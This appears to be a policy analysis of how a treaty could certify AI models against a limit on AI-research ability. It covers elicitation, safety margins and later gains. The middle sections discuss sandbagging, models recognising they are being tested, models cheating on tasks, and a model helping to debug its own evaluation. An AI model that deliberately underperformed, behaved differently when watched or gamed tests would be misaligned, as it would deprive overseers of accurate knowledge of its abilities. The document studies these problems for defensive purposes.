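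This is a problem for a treaty that fixes the scaffold so that verdicts are the same everywhere. If a treaty had set a limit of 60 percent on CORE-Bench and specified the team's scaffold, every inspector would have found Opus 4.5 legal and underestimated what it could do.

States cannot assume the problem will shrink as models improve. Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, more than the score of either weaker Claude model. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about 6 points. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the variation.

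METR's results are probably more stable because METR does more work before measuring. It uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model. According to Starace, it also spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study. Even so, METR treats the horizons in that study as lower bounds. The evidence suggests that a careful tester with a general scaffold often gets close to a model's best performance, but that nobody can tell in advance which models will be exceptions. A treaty body would therefore have to run several scaffolds, including the developer's own, and count the best valid result.

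### More attempts and more computing power

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt at each task. Stein-Perlman notes that the company later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and it rose to about 0.72. Extra attempts alone can produce a jump of this size. A model with a 15 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 73 percent of the time (1 − 0.85⁸).

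Allowing a model several attempts at a task is fair if its users would also get several and could recognise the best one, as they often can in AI research. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded in any of ten tries, reasoning that a developer could probably raise a 10 percent success rate fairly easily.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured the effect more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They let six models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. Compared with the first submission, scores rose by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and 10.4 points on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers did not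 tell the models whether their answers were correct.

A larger computing budget had much less effect on software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum budget on SWE-Bench Pro, and scores rose by 0.3 points. A smaller increase on TerminalBench added 1.3 points. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code, the time horizon barely changed. Budgets for software tests seem fairly generous already. By contrast, a tenfold increase added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

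A low score can still mean that a model ran out of budget. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally make better use of large budgets. A test with a budget that is ample when states sign a treaty could therefore understate the abilities of models released two years later by more than it understated those of the first models. For open-ended research, extra budget may not help much for now, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left much of theirs unused.

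### Fine-tuning, refusals and faults

Testers can also raise a model's score by fine-tuning it on similar tasks. A little training can teach a model what form of answer the test requires, or how to apply something it already knows. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small, ordinary model on a single worked example of a coding problem, and its score on a separate set of reasoning problems rose by 10 points.

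A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, even if it could have done the task. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that safeguards concealed more ability in larger models than in smaller ones, but it studied only two families of open-weight models and measured dangerous knowledge, not research ability.

Faults in a test can also lower a model's score. In Starace's experiment, a software error interrupted many of Opus 4.7's runs in the two scaffolds that suited it best. Counting those runs as failures would have halved the difference between scaffolds, from 28 points to 14. On CORE-Bench, the grading rules rejected correct answers to eight tasks, and a ninth task had become impossible. Fixing these errors raised Opus 4.5's score from 78 percent to 95 percent. Few people had noticed the errors when the best models scored about 20 percent, because few of those models' failures were near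 misses. Models close to a legal limit are the most likely to lose points this way.

All these effects make it hard to compare results from different testers. On some of the RE-Bench problems, a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it scored only 0.21 when Anthropic did. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 in the company's own test, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but *Frontier Lag* (2026) also cites METR research in which differences in elicitation were much larger than differences between versions of a model.

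### What good testers are supposed to do

In its published routine, METR chooses a scaffold using practice tasks, fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs the model six times on each task in a separate set. Staff check whether the model had enough computing budget, look for cheating with software and human reviewers, and correct the scores. METR says this usually takes at least one to two weeks.

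McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of a model's score against the computing power it uses, instead of a single score at one budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not reached the model's limit. This would be useful for a treaty because a certifier could refuse to certify any model whose curve had not levelled off.

The most detailed legal text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to developers of the most advanced models, and includes the automation of AI research among the possible sources of risk. Developers who sign the code promise several things about their tests:

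- They use elicitation that is at least state of the art, a phrase that the code defines as going "beyond best practice". They adjust computing budgets, scaffolds and tools, fine-tune the model, and work on its prompts.
- They match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools with which they expect others to use it.
- They give testers the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, enough computing power for repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that lower the score.
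- They allow enough time, and the code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

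A treaty could borrow most of this, but requiring testers only to match the skill of likely misusers would set the standard too low. Terrorists and criminals are usually worse at getting results from a model than the company that built it. With AI research, the people most likely to get a model past the treaty's threshold are a leading developer's own staff, who have the best scaffolds, plenty of chips and years of practice. The duty to match expected use comes closer to what a treaty needs, provided that it covers the tools a developer uses internally.

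Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether developers meet the standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares that standard with what eight developers have disclosed. But Stein-Perlman, who reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025, found that the companies did not disclose most details of their elicitation, and that the parts they did disclose were often poor.

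### When a developer wants a low score

The code assumes that developers will make an honest effort to bring out their models' abilities. Under a prohibition, a developer or state that wants to keep a model would benefit if the tester failed to find those abilities. It could submit a weaker version, withhold its best scaffold, or train the model to hide an ability. Unlike an ability removed by training, a hidden one could be used again after the test. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for a model's deliberate underperformance.

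Testers currently rely on developers to rule out the possibility that a test understates a model's abilities. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked OpenAI to confirm that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that OpenAI had shared any internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. This was sensible for a tester that the company had invited in, but a rival government would have no reason to accept the same arrangement.

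A model might also underperform without anyone intending it, if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Models are good at recognising tests. Li and colleagues measured how well twelve models could tell test transcripts from real use, using 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, a model scoring 0.89 rates the test transcript as more test-like 89 percent of the time. The newest model from each of the three leading American companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

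The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is more reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, only five of 25 models complied with requests noticeably more or less often when they appeared to be under observation. In another, models reacted more to tests of safety than to tests of ability, and a treaty test would measure ability. However, the models in these studies had little to lose by doing well. A treaty would make the consequences of a high score public, and later models would learn about them from their training data.

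METR read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none. It thought the model probably could not mislead testers without leaving traces, but called its own evidence weak.

### Whether fine-tuning recovers hidden ability

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied how well outsiders can catch a model that underperforms. One team prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability in tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones. In 160 hours of work, the second team could question the models and examine their internal workings but not train them, and it judged one of the five correctly. After 80 more hours in which it could also fine-tune them, it got two right.

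Fine-tuning was far better at restoring performance. Training on one correct example of the tested task brought back the full ability of every model that had been hiding some of it. The testers did not get the full benefit during the exercise because they ran out of time to apply the method to tasks that involve tools.

They also found it hard to identify the models that were hiding their ability, because fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, by about 10 points in two cases. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to accuse a developer of cheating, but much less of one for a certifier, who only needs to know what the model can do. A treaty could require fine-tuning before every test, so nobody would have to prove that a model had been hiding anything.

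*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal signals without retraining it. In eleven models that researchers had deliberately weakened, the method recovered 94 to 101 percent of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

These results are limited because the eleven models were much smaller than frontier models, and Taylor and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers. Both groups also studied models that people had weakened on purpose, so it is unclear whether the methods would work as well on a model that came to underperform by itself. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might be harder to restore, particularly if it adapted to resist the training.

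Fine-tuning also worked best when the example closely resembled the test. For a short coding problem, testers can get an example from a stronger model, as Taylor and colleagues did. If the model being tested is the strongest in the world, people have to supply the example. A treaty body that paid skilled people to complete two-month projects could use their solutions as examples, but it would need to use different projects for training and testing.

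A developer could fairly complain if fine-tuning taught the model something new. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, one model was hiding 13 points of ability on a set of computer security exercises, but fine-tuning raised its score by about 36. Some of the difference probably came from the model learning how to do the exercises. With enough training, a tester could push a permitted model above the treaty's limit and then report that it had been above the limit all along.

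States could limit how much fine-tuning the tester may do, perhaps to a small share of the computing power used in the original training. The treaty would then prohibit any model that is above the capability threshold after this modest amount of training. This is reasonable, since anyone who holds the weights could quickly do the same training.

### How large a margin states would need

Even with fine-tuning, tests would still understate a model's ability somewhat, and states could allow for this by setting the certification limit below the level they fear. The EU code already calls for a safety margin that accounts for "under-elicitation", but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max provides some numbers. METR recalculated the model's horizon in several ways to see how far too low its estimate might have been. The last column of the table converts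 each change into months of progress, using a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Calculation | Horizon | Multiple of the original | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 2 h 42 min | 1 | – |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Count cheating as success | 3 h 50 min | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Use the best result that any model achieved on each task | about 10 h | 3.7 | 6.8 |
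| Do this and leave out the faulty tasks | 15 h 35 min | 5.8 | 9.1 |

The last two rows describe a hypothetical agent that combines the luckiest run on each task. METR doubts that anyone could build an agent that does nearly as well with only one attempt per task, so these rows are best read as a generous upper bound on what better elicitation could have achieved at the time.

The CORE-Bench result gives a similar figure. If β is 1 in METR's curve, as in the earlier example, multiplying the odds of success on a task multiplies the horizon by the same factor. When Opus 4.5's score rose from 42 to 78 percent, its odds of success rose from about 0.7 to about 3.5, which corresponds to a horizon nearly five times as long. The conversion is rough because CORE-Bench is not part of METR's suite, but the gain came from a real model and a scaffold that anyone could use.

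A margin of about a factor of five therefore seems justified when a certifier has tried only one scaffold. With a line at 334 hours, the certifier would refuse any model that measured above 67 hours. Today's best models have horizons of about 40 hours, so at the current rate models would reach 67 hours in less than three months and 334 hours in 11 months.

States would need this margin as well as the one for statistical error. The stricter rule for doubtful cases lowers the limit to about 97 hours, and dividing that by five gives 19, so the treaty would prohibit today's best models. The two errors will seldom both be at their worst, so states could reasonably choose a less strict limit. But governments that expect dangerous models to be decades away might no longer think they could sign the treaty without giving anything up.

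A smaller margin would be defensible for a model that had been tested more thoroughly. If the certifier had fine-tuned the model and run it with several scaffolds, including the developer's own, the score should already reflect most of the CORE-Bench effect. Correcting for both faulty tasks and cheating would raise a horizon by a factor of about 1.8, if the two effects multiply. A twofold margin would cover that and put the limit at 167 hours, which models would reach in a little over seven months.

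This choice would also give developers a reason to cooperate. A company that handed over its best scaffold and allowed fine-tuning would face a limit of 167 hours, and one that refused would face 67. Rival states could also help, because they would want a competitor's model banned and so would try hard to bring out its abilities. If several teams tested the same model, one verified success would count even if every other team failed.

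None of these margins covers a model that is hiding its abilities, because METR's figures and the CORE-Bench result both come from people who wanted the model to do well. A developer trying to deceive the tester could make the gap between measured and actual ability as large as it liked, so no fixed margin would be safe. States would have to require fine-tuning for every important certificate, and the certifier would have to fine-tune the actual weights, which developers guard closely.

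## When a model improves after it has passed

A certificate records what testers could get a model to do at the time of the test. Even if the weights never change, people keep inventing better ways to use the model, which the testers could not have tried. The fourth premise is that these improvements leave a permitted model below the threshold, or raise its ability slowly enough for a new test to detect the change.

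### Where later gains come from

Fine-tuning is the most obvious way for a model to improve after it has passed. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the effect of fine-tuning depends less on the training method than on the examples. If the examples are better than the model's normal work, fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that the original model rarely or never showed. Somebody could therefore take a model certified in 2026 and train it on solutions that a much better model wrote in 2028.

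New scaffolds and tools can also improve a model, and newer models can write scaffolds for older ones. In experiments with the small model GPT-5.4-mini, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that scaffolds written by stronger models raised accuracy by up to 31 percentage points, compared with 17 for scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. So each new frontier model may raise the ability of models that passed long before.

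People can also use more computing power on each task. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) describes a system that puts a fixed model through repeated rounds of software development, in projects that can last days. With GPT-5.5, its score on a game-building benchmark rose from about 50 to 72 over three rounds. As computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to afford runs like this. People can also run many copies of a model, or have one model write code and a different one check it.

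### Compute-equivalent gain

These improvements are hard to compare because researchers measure them on different benchmarks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement.

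To calculate it, researchers take a model trained with *C* operations and measure its score with and without the enhancement. They then estimate *C′*, the number of operations that would have produced the higher score without the enhancement:

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* ÷ *C*

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations does as well with a web browser as a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations does without one, the browser has a gain of 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for about a dozen techniques. Most were above 5 and many were above 20.

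| Technique | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1 percent | Unchanged |
| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05 percent | 200 times as high |
| Running a model in an elaborate agent scaffold | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times as high |
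| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5 percent | Unchanged |

The low cost of these techniques matters as much for a treaty as the gains do. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Some of the fine-tuning they studied used less than 0.01 percent of the original computing, or less than $5,000 for GPT-4. Monitoring who trains frontier models might mean watching a handful of companies, but a very large number of people could afford to spend $5,000 on fine-tuning.

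The gains themselves are less reliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and inventors of a technique tend to publish results on benchmarks where it works well. A gain can also be high because extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. One of their calculations for a maths test gave an implausible gain of 1.2 million. The gains are often narrow too. For example, a calculator only helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining several techniques gives much less than the product of their separate gains.

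The estimates are also old. Before release, developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a tester in 2026 already sees most of the improvement from these techniques. A certifier needs to know how much improvement remains.

### Measurements on fixed models

Few researchers have tested a model at release and again a year later with the best tools then available. The closest thing to a repeated test comes from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports five cases in which someone submitted the same model and scaffold on different dates. In the most extreme case, three submissions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. In the other four, the results differed by only 13 to 41 tasks.

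The large difference may not come entirely from the scaffold. Liu and colleagues matched model names by hand because the records were inconsistent, so they may have treated two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one.

*Self-Harness* (2026) provides better-controlled evidence. It compares three open-weight models before and after an automatic process improved their scaffolds, with the weights fixed. The first row of the table repeats the lowest and highest of the three Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores from the leaderboard. The other rows give the open-weight models' results on tasks held out from the process. The last column converts the change in the odds of success into a multiple of the time horizon, assuming as before that β is 1.

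| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Multiple of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 39.6% | 62.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | SWE-bench Verified | 18.2% | 39.4% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 34.8% | 40.9% | 1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5% | 61.9% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5 | SWE-bench Verified | 48.5% | 50.0% | 1.1 |
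| GLM-5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 1.8 |

These multiples are rough. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with only 42 attempts per model, which would give each percentage a margin of error of about 15 points. The multiples also depend on the assumed β. A β of 0.5 would raise the multiple of 2.6 to 6.6.

Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task. Longer runs did not help much either. The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that scores can vary nearly as much between repeated runs of an unchanged system as between scaffolds. It also found that a scaffold's advantage with one model does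 not carry over to another.

When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it remeasured 14 older models, and their new time horizons generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because METR was updating its test rather than looking for the best new way to run each old model.

Stronger models may gain less from elaborate scaffolds. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared such scaffolds with a very simple one on SWE-bench Verified and found that their advantage was about 10 to 14 points for the weaker models and generally shrank as models improved. Davidson and colleagues, however, observed in 2023 that larger models often benefited more. The later finding is more relevant to today's models, but part of the decline is probably a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves most of the tasks has little room to improve.

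If a certifier has already tested a strong model in a good scaffold, known improvements seem likely to multiply its horizon by between 1 and 3. The evidence cannot cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, and another invention as useful as step-by-step reasoning could raise the horizons of many certified models at once.

### What the certificate covers

If a treaty certifies models that pass, it has to define "a model". The certificate could apply to one exact set of weights, to those weights in a named scaffold, or to every model derived from them.

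Exact weights are the easiest to identify. A certifier can compute a short fingerprint of the weights file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running tests inside secure hardware that can show that the weights and code in use later are the ones that were tested. They warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

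Adding a scaffold to the definition would make the certificate match more closely what the testers measured. But developers often update their scaffolds, and anyone who has the weights can run the model in a different scaffold. Even people who want credit for their results keep poor records. Liu and colleagues found a single usable model name in only 61 of 134 leaderboard submissions.

A certificate that covered every model derived from the tested one would spare small businesses from paying for a test each time they adapted a model to their own documents. It would also permit derived models that nobody had tested, so it would need to limit how much people can change the original.

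Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The developer's own later changes remain part of the original model. All the fine-tuning in the study by Davidson and colleagues falls below a third, including a maths dataset that used about 10 percent and had a gain of over 67. The European rule determines who has legal duties towards regulators, and a high limit is sensible for that purpose because it exempts people who make minor changes. The same limit would be far too loose for deciding what a certificate covers.

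| Case | Certificate for exact weights | Certificate for weights in a named scaffold | Certificate for all derived models | New provider under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy fine-tuned with 1 percent of the original computing | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Covered | No |
| A model distilled from the certified one | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Depends on the definition of "derived" | Depends on how its developer trained it |
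| A system that combines two certified models | Covered | Needs a new test | Covered, unless the treaty treats the system as a model | No, because it involves no training |

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, makes it harder to define in law which models derive from others. Davidson and colleagues studied one example, Orca, which researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's model LLaMA on explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca's weights derive from LLaMA's, but it learned many of its skills from OpenAI's models. If the law considered only weights, a certificate for LLaMA would cover Orca, even though Orca was trained to imitate a much more capable model. If the law also counted training on another model's answers, any model whose training data included text written by GPT-4 might count as derived from GPT-4.

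A distilled model is less worrying when its teacher is certified. Davidson and colleagues note that distillation needs a better model as the teacher, so it cannot improve the most capable models. A student of a certified model will therefore usually be below the treaty's limit too. The dangerous case is a certified model that learns from a prohibited one, or from a legal model that nobody has tested.

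A combination of two certified models can do more than either alone, but perhaps not much more. The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues found that at least one of the two solved 414. If their failures had been independent, that total would have been about 478, but they mostly failed at the same tasks. For the top ten entries, the total was 449. Reaching these totals would require always picking the right answer. The totals also don't cover models that work together, for instance by checking each other's code.

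The most workable rule may be to certify a model's weights for use in any scaffold. The certificate would also cover fine-tuned copies, up to the amount of training that the certifier tried during the test. A copy trained more than that would need its own test. A limit on computing alone would not account for the effect of better examples, so the treaty would also have to exclude from the certificate any copy trained on the answers of a more capable model. A system that combines models could keep its certificate unless the whole system scored above the limit, in which case the treaty would prohibit the combination.

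### How low the pass mark must be

States can allow for later gains in advance. If improvements may multiply a model's measured ability by a factor *g*, a model is safe only if it starts below the line divided by *g*:

pass mark = line ÷ *g*

Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer of this kind. Companies have rarely said how large their buffers are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy only 25 percent for its treatment of later enhancements, because the company said it accounted for the uncertainty but didn't specify the size of its buffer.

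Suppose the line is again 334 hours and *g* is 2.6, the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pass mark is then 128 hours. The table combines this adjustment with the previous section's margins for imperfect testing. The models' horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

| Other margins | Pass mark with *g* = 2.6 | Current and recent models that fail |
|---|---|---|
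| None | 128 hours | None |
| Twofold, for a thorough test | 64 hours | None |
| Fivefold, for a test with one scaffold | 26 hours | GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours) |
| Fivefold, plus the strict rule for statistical error | 7.5 hours | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16), Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12), GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3) |

Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon Cotra put at about five hours, would pass even in the last row. GPT-5.6 Sol could fail in the second row as well if METR discarded the attempts in which it cheated, because that raises its horizon to 71 hours.

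The compute-equivalent gain leads to a stricter pass mark, but converting it into a horizon takes some assumptions. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, more computing and better methods together are worth a 9-fold increase in training. At METR's earlier trend, a doubling about every 131 days, horizons grew roughly 7-fold in a year. A gain of 5 would then equal about nine months of progress and multiply the horizon by about 4.1. With the twofold margin for a thorough test, the pass mark would be 41 hours, almost exactly the horizon of the best models now.

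A treaty can also build in a margin by counting a task as solved at a lower success rate, such as the 10 percent in Anthropic's early policy. If β is 1, a model succeeds 10 percent of the time on tasks nine times as long as its 50 percent horizon. A treaty that prohibited models with at least a 10 percent success rate on two-month tasks would therefore cover any model with a 50 percent horizon of 37 hours or more, which probably includes GPT-6 Astra.

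These calculations probably count some improvements twice. If a certifier tests a model in a poor scaffold, part of the gain from a better scaffold next year only makes up for the weak test, and the fivefold margin already covers that part. A single multiplier is also a simplification. Nguyen and Fithian showed that a tenfold rise in the horizon can be easy in one part of the scale and hard in another, so a *g* measured on tasks of an hour or two may be wrong for tasks of two months.

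Whether the treaty affects anybody now depends on the choice of *g*. With thorough testing and a *g* of 2.6, the treaty would not yet prohibit any of these models. A government that feared surprises could reasonably ask for a *g* of 5 or more, which would ban some of today's commercial products.

### Expiry dates and new tests

States could accept a smaller margin if certificates expired, because the margin would only have to cover gains made before the next test. Over any long period, a fixed set of weights is unlikely to improve faster than the frontier as a whole, which benefits from new weights as well as new scaffolds. If frontier horizons double every 3.6 months, a margin of 2.6 should therefore last at least five months. Fixed models may well improve much more slowly. If their horizons doubled once a year, the same margin would last more than 16 months.

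Each new test would have to use the best scaffolds and fine-tuning methods of the day, or it would only repeat the old result. Some events, such as the release of a scaffold that greatly improves the performance of several models, should also trigger a test before the certificate expires. If a model failed a retest, its developer would have to withdraw it, even if customers had built their businesses on it. Those customers would have an incentive to oppose strict retesting.

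METR has tried something like a certificate for future models. In its review of GPT-5, METR found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked that the new model's architecture and training had not changed in ways that undermined this finding. The horizon had risen 18 percent, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, but the top of the new model's confidence interval was 5 hours 50 minutes, more than two and a half times GPT-5's horizon.

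A certificate of this kind avoids a full test for each minor release, but it relies on a forecast, and a careful forecaster can easily be wrong by more than the margin allows. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon of any model at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November the best models had reached about 40 hours.

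States could also require anyone who modifies a certified model beyond the permitted amount, for example by fine-tuning it, to report the change and submit the modified model for testing. Large companies and cloud providers could realistically comply. But someone who spends $5,000 on fine-tuning cannot pay for a test that costs millions, so the certifier would need a cheap screening test and would run the full test only on models that scored well.

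Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who run a model on their own machines also monitor what customers send to it and what it returns, and block attempts to enhance it in dangerous ways. A developer that did this reliably would need a smaller margin. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose combining close monitoring of a data centre with strong security to keep weights from leaving it.

### Why open weights are different

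None of these remedies can recall a model whose weights are public, even if a new test shows that it now exceeds the treaty's limit. If its certificate expires, everyone who has downloaded it is immediately in violation, including people who have never heard of the treaty.

Inspectors also could not easily find the people who modify a model after it has passed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that as the computing needed to violate an AI agreement shrinks, locating hidden computers is the first part of enforcement to become impractical. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

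Suppose a developer trained an open-weight model on 50,000 such chips for three months. Fine-tuning it with 1 percent of that computing would take 500 chips over the same period and draw about half a megawatt, a twentieth of the smallest load that satellites can reliably detect. Fine-tuning it with 0.01 percent would take five chips, which would fit in an office, and giving it a better scaffold would require no training.

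The certifier therefore has to decide before publication, with a margin large enough to last as long as people are likely to use the model. If fixed models doubled their horizons once a year and people used this one for three years, *g* would be 8 and the pass mark 42 hours. Adding the twofold margin for a thorough test would lower it to 21 hours, and developers could not publish the weights of a model as capable as today's best. States that depend on open-weight models because they have no frontier developer of their own would have good reason to object.

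States could reduce the guesswork by delaying publication of a model's weights. For a year, the developer would offer the model only through its own service, while outsiders built scaffolds and fine-tuned it under supervision. The certifier would then test the best version anyone had produced, and permit publication if the score had levelled off well below the treaty's threshold. The delay would reveal most of the easy gains, but an important new technique might still appear after publication, when nobody could withdraw the weights.

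## What happened when companies applied their own thresholds

Only AI companies have repeatedly decided whether real models are above a threshold for AI research ability. Each decision relies on the first three premises, because the company has to interpret its definition, choose tests that track it, and get the model to perform close to its best. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are the most useful to follow because it made several, explained each one, and let METR review one of them.

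### Tests that could only clear a model

In February 2026 Anthropic's policy still had its entry-level threshold, so the company had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely. If it had decided that the model could, Anthropic could still have released it, but would have had to meet a security standard it already applied to the model and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

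Anthropic had built a set of "rule-out" tests for this purpose. A model that fails them presumably lacks skills that AI research requires, so a low score is enough to place it below the threshold. A high score only means that somebody has to look more closely. Opus 4.6 passed most of these tests, so they no longer helped to show that it was below the threshold. The table gives four of the results, along with those that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

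| Task | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up code for AI chips | 300 times, worth about 40 hours of expert work | 190 times, or 427 in an experimental scaffold | 399 times |
| Forecast a series of numbers (lower error is better) | 5.3, about 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90 percent of the hard cases, about 40 hours | 65.8 percent | 77.2 percent |
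| Small versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The 0.6 threshold in the last row was the task designer's judgement. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604. A treaty that used this test and threshold would have prohibited both Opus models for exceeding it by about a hundredth of a point.

The chip task shows how much results can depend on elicitation. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 fell just short of that speed-up in the standard scaffold, but in the experimental one it far exceeded the speed-up that would take an expert a full working week. Luck also plays a part, because these are the best results from many runs. Opus 4.5 had reached a 252-fold speed-up in the standard scaffold, more than its successor.

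Opus 4.6 failed some of the tests. It fell far short on the compiler test, and it solved an average of 21.2 of 45 difficult software bugs when it needed more than 22.5. By the logic of a rule-out test, one clear failure might have been enough to declare the model safe. Anthropic did not argue this, probably rightly, because a model can be poor at writing compilers for odd languages and still be very good at running experiments. But this left the tests unable to settle the matter, since passing them did not show that the model was above the threshold and nobody was willing to rely on the failures to show that it was below.

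Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test the model and to analyse the results. The company thought the risk was small for this model because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in it. A rival government would probably worry more about a model helping to test itself.

### A survey of sixteen people

Because the tests were saturated, the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that better scaffolds and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

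At first, 11 of the 16 people called this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted those five again, explaining that several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as that the model could hardly manage a week-long task even with human help. After these conversations, Anthropic concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

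It makes sense to ask staff because they see the model fail at real work in ways that a benchmark with clear instructions seldom captures. They told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job and, with some guidance, sometimes did a week of a junior researcher's work in less than a day. But they said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic argued that measuring effects on actual research could be cheaper, and eventually more accurate, than building another fixed set of tasks.

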